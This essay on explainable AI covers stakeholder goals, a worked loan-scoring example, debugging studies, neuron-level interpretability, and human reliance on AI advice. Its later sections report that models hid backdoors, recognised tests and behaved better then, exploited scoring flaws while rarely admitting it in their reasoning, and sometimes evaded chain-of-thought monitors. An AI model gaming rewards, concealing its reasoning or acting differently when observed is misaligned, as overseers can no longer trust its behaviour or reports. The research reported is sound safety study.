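# Can explanations of AI systems provide control, accountability and human agency at once?

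## What explanations are asked to do, and for whom

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. The need for it comes mostly from machine learning. Engineers choose a model's general form and the data to train it on, and a training procedure then sets the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions. Because nobody chose those numbers one by one, even the engineers may not know why the model gave one output rather than another. Such a model is usually called a black box. Engineers are not the only people who want explanations, since banks use models to assess loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

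An explanation can show how a system works and still not meet its users' needs. Early AI systems ran on explicit logic and could print out every step of an inference. Gunning and Aha (2019) recall in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that explanations built on these printouts still fell short of what users needed.

What people need from an explanation depends on their role. Engineers, meaning anyone who builds or changes the system, want to correct it. Operators, such as loan officers and doctors, use its output in their work and want to know when to go along with it. Overseers are courts, regulators, auditors or managers with the power to question and judge those responsible, and they want somebody to answer for what happened. Affected people are those the system helps make decisions about, and they want to be able to do something about the result. *What Do We Want From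 Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) divides the roles more finely, adding the "deployers" who choose to bring a system into a workplace. It reviews more than 100 publications and lists 29 aims that people hope explanations will serve, from legal compliance to scientific insight.

### An answer to somebody's question

An explanation answers a why-question about a system or one of its decisions, for a particular person and a particular use. Why-questions nearly always involve an alternative, stated or implied. A woman who asks why the bank refused her a loan may mean "why did it refuse me rather than approve me?" or "why me and not my brother, who earns the same?" To answer the question about her brother, the bank has to point to a difference between them. It can't cite her income, even if low income was the main reason for the refusal, because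 his is the same. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from Britain's national academy of sciences, draws the same point from psychology, noting that people tend to ask why one decision was made instead of another and that explanations select only some of the factors involved.

The explanation needed also depends on the person. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, borrows the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. Opacity is therefore always relative to someone. A bank teller can do the job knowing what kind of value goes in each field and which output to pass on. An engineer who maintains the same system must be able to identify its parameters and intervene on them, but the teller would learn nothing useful from a full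 list of those parameters.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper, holds that a model of an explanation must represent the decisions the listener faces as well as what the listener knows. There is some evidence that ordinary people think this way. In 2018, citizens' juries in Britain considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job applicants, matching kidney donors with recipients and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The Royal Society reports that jurors put accuracy first in the medical cases and cared more about an explanation where someone would need it to challenge a decision or change their own behaviour.

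### Ana's application

Suppose an imaginary lender scores every loan applicant with the following rule, and approves anyone who scores 5 or more:

score = 2 × income (in €10,000s) − 3 × missed payments − open credit lines + years at current address

Ana earns €30,000, has missed one payment, has two open credit lines and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 3, and the lender refuses her. The average applicant earns €40,000, has missed no payments, has two open credit lines, has lived at the same address for three years, and scores 8 − 0 − 2 + 3 = 9.

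| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Attribution | Change that would be enough by itself | Ana's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €40,000 | −2 | €10,000 more | 5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 | None missed | 6 |
| Open credit lines | 2 | 2 | 0 | Both closed | 5 |
| Years at address | 2 | 3 | −1 | Two more years | 5 |

An attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. For this rule, each share is the difference between Ana and the average applicant on that input, multiplied by the input's weight. Her income is one unit lower and each unit is worth two points, so its share is −2. The shares add up to −6, the gap between her score of 3 and the average applicant's 9. They depend on the comparison, though. If Ana is compared instead with someone who has no credit lines but is otherwise average, that person scores 11, the gap becomes −8, and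 the credit lines' share goes from 0 to −2. In models where inputs interact, for example where the effect of income depends on the number of missed payments, the person computing the attributions also needs a convention for dividing up the joint effect.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Ana was two points short, and any one of the four changes in the table would have made up those points. One of them is closing both her credit lines, even though their attribution is zero. It is zero because the attributions explain why Ana scored 3 rather than the average applicant's 9, and she has as many credit lines as the average applicant. The counterfactuals explain why the lender refused her rather than approving her, which doesn't depend on anyone else's finances.

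Both of these are about one decision. A whole-model description covers every decision the system could make. This lender's formula and cut-off are a complete description, but nobody can write down a large neural network in a line like that. The Royal Society describes some ways round this. Engineers can use only models simple enough to read, or split a system into stages and make the important ones readable. Researchers from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital split their system for retinal scans into two networks. The first marks the features of disease in the image, the second makes a diagnosis from the marked-up map, and doctors can inspect the map. Engineers can also build a simpler proxy model that imitates the black box, but the proxy may give the same outputs while relying on different features of the data. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the system did, so the proxy's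 description of the original would then be plausible but not faithful.

System documentation records what people did, which the formula doesn't show: who chose the four inputs, which past loans they used to set the weights, who set the cut-off at 5 and who may change it. In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, Bryson (2019) lists a description of the human actions behind a system as one of the useful kinds of explanation. She thinks all commercial AI should come with one, because humans are the only beings the law can hold accountable.

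Ana could have all four kinds of explanation, each of them faithful, and still not know whether the lender was right to refuse her. For that she needs a justification, meaning a case for the outcome. The lender would have to show that people who have missed a payment default more often, and by enough to warrant three points. It would also have to defend counting years at an address, which may work against people who rent. Explanation and justification are easy to confuse because people so often want explanations in order to judge justifications. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says that most XAI research treats explanation as a way for interested parties to assess whether an automated decision is justified. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) puts justifying a model's use in a separate category from exposing the model's mechanism or making its output understandable.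 That separation seems right, if only because a faithful explanation will sometimes show that a decision is indefensible.

### Newman's three domains

Engineers, users and policymakers all say they want "explainability", and Jessica Newman (2021), in Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*, argues that they mean rather different things by it. Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the goals of three domains and took each domain's goals from a single document. For engineering she used Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), a survey of XAI research. For deployment, where people work with finished systems, she used an overview of the XAI programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2017. Governance comes from the Royal Society's briefing. Her table is a set of three separate lists, and the entries in a row have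 no special connection:

| Engineering | Deployment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure efficacy | Explain its rationale | Promote trust |
| Improve control | Characterize strengths and weaknesses | Protect against bias |
| Improve performance | Inform future expectations | Follow regulations and policies |
| Discover information | Promote human-machine cooperation | Enable human agency |

People in engineering, deployment and governance all want assurance that the system does its job. Newman observes that engineering also emphasises control, which the other two either take for granted or do not prioritise, and that only governance emphasises human agency. She also finds that each domain has a different feedback loop, the path by which a response to an explanation leads to a change in the system, and that change to new explanations. The input comes from engineers in engineering and from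 users in deployment, and only the governance loop takes in effects on wider communities. Engineers expect to keep changing the system, while everyone else would like it to stay the same long enough to form expectations about it or write rules for it.

In practice, explanations do not serve the domains equally. Newman cites a 2020 study, with about 30 interviewees from 20 organisations, in which most uses of explanation methods were internal. Engineers used them as sanity checks on their own models. Participants said the main obstacle to giving explanations to end users was that their organisations were unclear about what the explanations were for. They also cited privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good enough information in real time.

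### Checking the comparison against its sources

The governance column of Newman's table differs most from its source. The Royal Society gives seven reasons for wanting interpretable systems. The table includes four and omits three, all of which concern developers: improving a system's design, assessing its risks and vulnerabilities, and verifying its outputs. The omission matters for her claim about control, because her example of what engineers mean by control is making vulnerabilities and flaws visible, which the Royal Society also asks for. At least one other governance body, the US standards institute NIST, asks for this in a general way. It lists quality control of an AI system among the situations that call for explanations, next to legal requirements and customer relations.

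DARPA's documents also cover control slightly more than the table suggests. In the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), lists six questions that users of current systems cannot get answered, the last of which is "How do I correct an error?" The matching list for future systems ends with "I know why you erred", which falls short of knowing how to correct the error. The programme's measures of a good explanation include correctability, but label it "extra credit". This fits Newman's wording, that other domains do not prioritise control, better than the stronger claim that they have no interest in it. DARPA's definition of explainable AI covers only the top three entries in the deployment column, which do not include partnership. That idea appears in the surrounding text, where Gunning and Aha write of users managing "artificially intelligent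 partners".

On the engineering side, *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) summarises Adadi and Berrada's four reasons as justifying decisions, enhancing control, improving models and discovering knowledge. "Ensure efficacy" in the table is therefore Newman's narrow rendering of "justify". Anonymous reading notes on the survey put compliance with laws such as the EU's data protection regulation under "justify", which would make justification partly a governance goal. "Control" also has a narrow sense here. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Christoph Molnar reads Adadi and Berrada's "control" as debugging and finding errors, and classes it under improvement.

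Other people use the word "control" differently. Langer and colleagues assign debugging to developers but "controllability", the retention of human control over a system, to users. Joshua Brand, a philosopher of AI ethics at Télécom Paris, connects explanation with "meaningful human control", by which he means that people can justify a course of action in morally important situations and so take responsibility for it. Whether control belongs to engineering depends on which of these meanings someone has in mind. The wider literature isn't much help in deciding who wants what. Langer and colleagues say they assigned a stakeholder by common sense where a paper named none. Nine of the eleven works they cite on controllability include no empirical investigation, and neither do 23 of the 25 they cite on accountability.

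One document per domain is thin evidence, and a military research programme is a poor proxy for the hospitals and banks that use AI systems. Newman's point about agency holds up better than her point about control, with one qualification. DARPA's intended audience is an analyst or vehicle operator who relies on the system's output, but Adadi and Berrada also consider the person affected by a decision. According to the reading notes, their justification for decisions includes defending them as fair and complying with the "right to explanation" in EU law. In the notes, however, that right appears as a legal requirement to meet, and none of the four reasons listed there includes helping anyone to challenge a decision or change its outcome. Newman's feedback loops also mostly hold up, except that the Royal Society has the engineers' loop as well as the public one. The idea that each goal belongs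 to a particular domain does not hold up. Control, partnership, accountability and agency are different requirements, but a single organisation, or even a single briefing, can include several of them.

### Four abilities

Explanations can easily meet a goal like "promote trust", but meeting it is sometimes worse than failing. The Royal Society warns that a plausible explanation can give users undeserved confidence in a system. It is better to require that an explanation enable people to do something specific, since one can test this by setting them a task.

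Being able to do something also takes more than information. Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system having a property, such as fairness, and people knowing whether it does. They argue that explanations mainly help people know. Similarly, an explanation might make it clear to Ana that the lender has no appeals process without making her any better able to appeal.

Control is the ability to find a fault in the system, change the system and confirm that the change worked. To test it at Ana's lender, an examiner could secretly reverse the sign of the address term, so that long residence lowers the score, and then give the engineers their usual explanations. The engineers pass if they find the fault, fix it and show on fresh applications that the scores are right again. An engineer who finds the fault but has no access to the rule does not have control.

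In a partnership, an operator and a system decide together to make better decisions than either would alone. Testing for this requires the error rates of the loan officers alone, the system alone, and the two together. Experiments often leave one of these out. Gunning and Aha, for example, describe an evaluation that compares users who receive full explanations, partial explanations or none, as well as users of a baseline system that cannot explain itself. Because all of these users work with an AI system, the evaluation can show that explanations help, but not that users make better decisions with the system than without it.

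Accountability is a relation in which an identified party must explain and justify its conduct to an overseer who can impose consequences. Whether explanations provide accountability therefore depends on what the overseer can do. A regulator could select Ana's refusal and ask who set the cut-off at 5, and on what grounds. If nobody in particular has to reply, or if the regulator can do nothing about a bad reply, the lender is not accountable, however good its formula looks. Documentation helps identify who must reply, but the power to impose consequences has to come from law or a contract.

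Human agency is an affected person's ability to understand a decision, challenge it or act to change its outcome. Ana might contest the refusal, which means challenging it as wrong or unjustified before someone who can reverse it. The missed payment, for example, might have been her old bank's mistake. Or she might seek recourse, a change she can make herself to obtain a better decision, such as closing her two credit lines. (In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar also uses "recourse" for contesting.) A fair test would be to give her the lender's explanation and ask her why it refused her. The next step would be to see whether she can get the disputed payment reviewed, or name a step within her power and check that the lender approves her once she has taken it. With the attributions alone, she would probably name the wrong step, since they attribute none of the refusal to the credit lines.

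## Explaining a system so that engineers can correct it

To correct a system, an engineer has to notice a fault, find its cause, change the system, and confirm that the change fixed the fault and broke nothing else. An explanation that helps a lot with one of these steps may not help at all with the next.

Suppose the address term in the lender's rule gets the wrong sign by accident, rather than through an examiner's test. The average applicant now scores 8 − 0 − 2 − 3 = 3 instead of 9, and the lender starts refusing ordinary customers. The engineer can notice this by counting refusals, without any explanation, and can then use the attributions to locate the cause. Ana now scores 6 − 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and the share for her two years at her address has changed from −1 to +1. She moved more recently than the average applicant and this now raises her score, so the address term must be wrong. The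 attributions don't show how it went wrong. If somebody mistyped the sign, the engineer can correct it. If the lender sets its weights by training on past loans and those records are corrupt, the fault will return with the next round of training.

Suppose the engineer cleans the records and retrains. The address weight returns to normal, but the penalty for a missed payment drops from three points to one. Everything the engineer was looking at seems fine, because the average applicant, who has missed no payments, scores 9 again and the share for Ana's address is back to −1. But Ana now scores 6 − 1 − 2 + 2 = 5 and gets the loan. Anyone can read the new penalty off a rule this short, but nobody can do that with a large network, so the engineer has to run the repaired system on many applications, including ones with missed payments, and compare its decisions with those the system made before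 the fault.

Testing can miss a fault when the test data share it. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Explanations to Society*, mention a classifier for cancer scans that had learned to rely on the resolution of the scanner's camera. Testing it on more scans from the same cameras would only have confirmed its accuracy. In such a case, an explanation might be the only thing that makes an engineer suspicious.

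### How organisations have used explanations

Newman's evidence that explanations mostly stayed inside organisations comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020). Besides the roughly 30 interviewees she mentions, the study included about 20 data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools, and most of these struggled to debug models that performed badly. The paper lists eight uses of explanations. Engineers received the explanation in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received it in the other three, so none went to the person the decision was about. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so the sample leans towards those with an interest in the subject.

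One company in the study was building software to read drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which are attributions that colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. A detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. As one remedy, the company trained separate models for signs such as closed eyes and yawns and combined their outputs with a simple model, so that engineers could see which signs had led the system to classify a driver as drowsy. Checking the whole dataset for such faults was harder. An engineer can look through the heatmaps for one video, but the company had 100 million frames, and averaging that many heatmaps gives a meaningless result.

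Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM for *Questioning the AI*. Several who worked on tools for analysts or for training models wanted explanations to be part of a feedback loop, so that a user could tell the system it had misjudged a situation. But the interviewees also described users who wanted help with a decision, or a sense of what the system could and could not do. These findings probably differ from those of Bhatt and colleagues because designers speak for a product's customers, while many of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed build models themselves.

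Engineers seem to be using tools that explain trained models more than they used to. In the survey *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024), practitioners wanted such tools more than any other kind but seldom used the ones that existed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, finds that practitioners have made them part of their daily work since 2023. They increasingly customise SHAP and LIME, two popular programs for computing attributions, to suit the people who will read the results.

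It is less clear whether this work leads to corrections. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people usually generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Debugging was a goal for 18 of them and regulatory compliance for only 3. Twenty-six said the methods had helped at least moderately. But 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 8 had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, so the 26 positive answers are weak evidence that the methods helped.

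Companies now also run AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools and sometimes other agents. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 specialists and surveyed 370 executives about what they need in order to govern agents. Both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have an interest in the answer. They report a move away from attributions and towards records of which agent did what, and with whose permissions. About 76% of the executives rated audit trails critical or highly critical, and 80% said the same of safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks a policy. Some interviewees wanted a kill switch. Blocking an agent doesn't require knowing what caused the fault, which is valuable in an emergency, but the fault will still be there when someone switches the agent back on.

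### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers have tested whether explanations reveal faults by deliberately planting faults in models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in their data who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. The model learned to use the tag as a shortcut. To confirm this, they added the tag to X-rays that the model had put in other age groups and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a model as defective if more than 85% switched and as sound if fewer than 10% did. This check doesn't use an explanation, and it works very well for anyone who already suspects the tag.

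They then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods with an ideal heatmap highlighting only the tag. On their similarity scale, two random images score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 counts as high. The defective model's heatmaps for tagged X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so an engineer who thought to look at a tagged X-ray would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem. But heatmaps for a sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On photographs of dogs, the simplest method ranked the two models in the wrong order, with 0.71 for the defective model and 0.76 for the sound one. None of the methods reliably exposed a model that relied on a blurred background.

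An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag is worse off, because they have only untagged images to look at. For three of the four methods, the defective model's heatmaps for untagged X-rays did differ from the sound model's, with similarity scores below 0.4. But someone debugging a model normally has no sound version to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that most influenced an output, TCAV scores, or no explanation. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

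| Explanation | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Explanations did make people warier of the defective model, but they still didn't reject it. Its median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with most of them. The median was lower only among people who had both the warning and TCAV, which let them look up the suspect concept by name. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods when nobody knows the shortcut in advance, and concludes that some methods may be able to detect one. However, this conclusion is about the information in the explanation, which people may still fail to use.

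In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company using explanations to look for problems in a model. Each participant received a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with a tool for explaining it. Some used SHAP, and others had a generalised additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. One who didn't remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts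 at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues gave about half the participants scrambled explanations that presented the least important inputs as the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as ready to deploy it as those who saw the real explanations. Over two thirds of all participants rated the model above neutral for deployment. Participants with the readable model answered questions about the charts more accurately than those with SHAP, which supports using readable models where they perform well enough.

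Together, the two experiments suggest that explanations are better for checking a suspicion than for raising one. An engineer should list what might be wrong before opening the explanation tool, then test each item directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they added the tag and counted the switches.

### Looking inside large models

The networks behind chatbots have no short list of named inputs like income and missed payments, so interpretability researchers look for meaningful parts inside the network. The natural candidates are neurons, units that each compute one number from the numbers before them and fire when the result is large. For years, though, most researchers thought individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks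 have more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. So researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's activity into "features" that each came closer to representing one concept, and studied those instead.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped publish that early evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and others misread it. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron seems to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on what counts as "one thing".

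*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that researchers could trace causes through a model using neurons, as compactly as with autoencoder features. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied technical evidence for Cammarata's essay. When the team kept only the strongest 8% or so of one model's neurons for each word or piece of a word and switched off the rest, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

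*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models, holding the rise in error at that same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs falls from 38% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. An engineer tracing a single output therefore has more to read as models grow, even if each neuron is perfectly clear.

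Experts disagree widely about this work. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be about right, because labels for the neurons do not explain how the neurons work together.

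To control a system, engineers need to be able to use the parts that an explanation identifies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, using models whose weights are public. Each neuron they studied multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running state that later layers read. Adding the same list by hand pushes the model towards the neuron's concept, a technique known as steering. Neurons steered models about as well as methods that need training. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

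Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had acquired hidden behaviours through further training, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears in its input. They compared every neuron with its counterpart in the model before that training, and this helped an auditor find the behaviour. An engineer in Adebayo's position lacks an earlier version to compare with, but most developers could have one if they kept a copy of the model from before each round of training.

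Simpler methods can still outperform interpretability tools. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two Gemma models bring a chosen concept into their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by further training, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either. So even if steering with neurons works as well as other steering methods, it may still work less well than a plainly worded instruction. Even Goodfire's staff have discussed cases where autoencoder features detect things like harmful intent less well than a classifier trained on the model's raw activity, according to the podcast notes *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Prompting or retraining is the sensible place to start when engineers can already describe the behaviour they want to change, while interpretability is more useful when they don't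 know what they are looking for.

Explanations can also help engineers when they can't trust a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the assessment published with the model, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations linked to fake or suspicious situations, the model in some cases misbehaved more often. At least some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, which more tests of the same sort would not have shown. Suppressing the representations also gave better evidence than observing them, because it showed that they affected behaviour. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported in April 2026 that representations of emotion concepts in the same model also causally influence its outputs.

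It is harder to say how far the findings about neurons carry over to the most capable models. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, points out that outsiders cannot check models whose designs are secret.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning reads like an explanation, and engineers get it without extra work. Some specialists in Elsayed and Jones's study called agents' records, which include their reasoning, a "gold-mine" for debugging because they show the steps that led to a decision.

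But the reasoning is text that the model generated, and it may leave out things that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint must have made a difference, so faithful reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

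Those models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The task also matters, because a model can use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to do without written steps. Even then, a developer that penalises suspicious reasoning during training may end up teaching the model to leave it out.

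An engineer can use a model's written reasoning as a source of leads. If the model mentions a hint, the engineer can remove it and test whether it mattered. The engineer learns very little from reasoning that contains nothing odd. For agents, it helps to keep the reasoning separate from the log of tool calls, because the surrounding software can record each call as it happens, whatever the model writes about it.

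### Understanding without control

Engineers can sometimes explain a fault but not correct it, for example when they have no procedure for changing what the explanation identifies. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop participant whose organisation had language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris. The organisation had no procedure for a data scientist to expose such associations and change them. According to the paper, few techniques exist for updating a model in response to what someone sees in an explanation.

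In other cases, engineers can change the system but cannot verify that the change worked. Amazon built a recruiting tool that learned to prefer men because it had trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men. Although the cause was clear, Gilpin and colleagues note that Amazon could not have ensured that a modified version was unbiased. The company abandoned the tool.

A manager can look for the same weakness by asking engineers to predict which outputs a change will affect before they make it. This is easy at Ana's lender, where cutting the penalty for a missed payment from three points to one adds two points for every payment an applicant has missed and leaves everyone else's score alone. If engineers have labelled a neuron in a large model but cannot make even a rough prediction of this kind, they have only described the neuron and must make the change to learn its effects.

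The final check can also mislead. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test it with questions on the subject, where a lower score looks like success. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models that had gone through this process and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. The explanation revealed a problem that the test had missed, but developers still need a method that removes the knowledge.

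## Explaining a system so that operators can work with it

An operator and a system pass the test of partnership if they make better decisions together than either would alone. A pair can outperform the operator and still make worse decisions than the system would by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call outperforming both "synergy" and outperforming the person alone "augmentation". Augmentation may be all that an organisation can ask for where law or safety requires a person to decide. But a loan officer who knows nothing about lending could achieve it by copying any decent system.

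To pass the full test, the operator has to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways to fail, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Raising an operator's trust reduces under-reliance but tends to increase over-reliance. An operator who trusts the system completely gets the same score as the system alone, so the pair cannot pass.

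### One hundred applications

Suppose a loan officer at Ana's lender decides 100 applications. Each has a right answer, yes or no, and the system's advice is right for 80 of them. The officer would get 75 right alone. When the advice comes without an explanation, the officer accepts 90% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. When the lender adds a persuasive explanation, these rates rise to 96% and 80%.

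| | Accepting everything | Plain advice | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 80 | 72 | 76.8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Right decisions** | **80** | **82** | **80.8** |
| All advice accepted | 100 | 82 | 92.8 |

With plain advice, the officer corrects 10 of the system's mistakes and adds 8 new ones, so the pair gets two more right than the system alone. With the explanation, the officer accepts nearly 93 pieces of advice instead of 82, and a survey would probably show higher trust. But the pair gets only 80.8 right on average. It still passes the test, so the lender would not notice the drop in accuracy unless it also compared the explanation with plain advice.

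The effect of extra trust depends on how accurate the system is. Here the system is right four times as often as it is wrong, so accepting right advice one percentage point more often offsets accepting wrong advice four points more often. The explanation raised acceptance of right advice by 6 points, enough to offset a 24-point rise for wrong advice, but acceptance of wrong advice rose by 30. If the system were right 95% of the time, one point would offset 19. An explanation could then raise average accuracy even if the officer almost stopped correcting the system, which would do more harm than good if the system's rare mistakes were very serious.

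Measuring all this is harder at a real lender, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could test officers on past loans, but those loans went only to applicants it approved.

### DARPA's user studies

The DARPA programme aimed to produce appropriate trust, and Gunning and Aha list separate measures for users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, trust and task performance. Late in the programme, Turek, one of its leaders, summarised the results in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through online crowdwork. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

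The slides also list a more hopeful finding, that explanations help more when the system is wrong, but they don't give the error rates needed to tell whether the partnerships passed the test. In one study, radiologists who were shown examples chosen to explain a system's diagnoses of collapsed lungs were better at predicting the system's answer than the patient's condition. Being able to predict the answer is useful, but the radiologist still has to judge whether it is correct.

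One team in the programme got better results by changing what people did with explanations. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) begins with a study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Some saw which parts of the screen the AI attended to, some saw the rewards it expected from each move, and others saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both described the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, success at predicting the AI's next move varied widely from one situation to the next.

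The team then adapted the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Reviewers predict what the AI will do, then describe what happened, explain why, and suggest what the AI should have done differently. In a later experiment, two groups of experienced players used the same explanations to look for flaws in an AI's reasoning, but only one group followed the procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 in the other. It also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

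This is good evidence for the procedure, though finding flaws in a recorded game is a different task from making decisions with a system. The procedure would suit training. Before officers at Ana's lender start using the system, they could predict its decisions on old applications and learn which kinds it gets wrong, although an update might change which kinds those are.

### Accepting wrong advice

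Before 2020, many studies appeared to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) examined eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in every one, the system alone would have done better than the team. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and people with the system 74.6%, but the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. The participants may simply have been copying a system much better than they were.

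Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and its confidence, an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the answer reached 88%, which was not significantly different. In all three tasks, people working with the system were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations to the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy.

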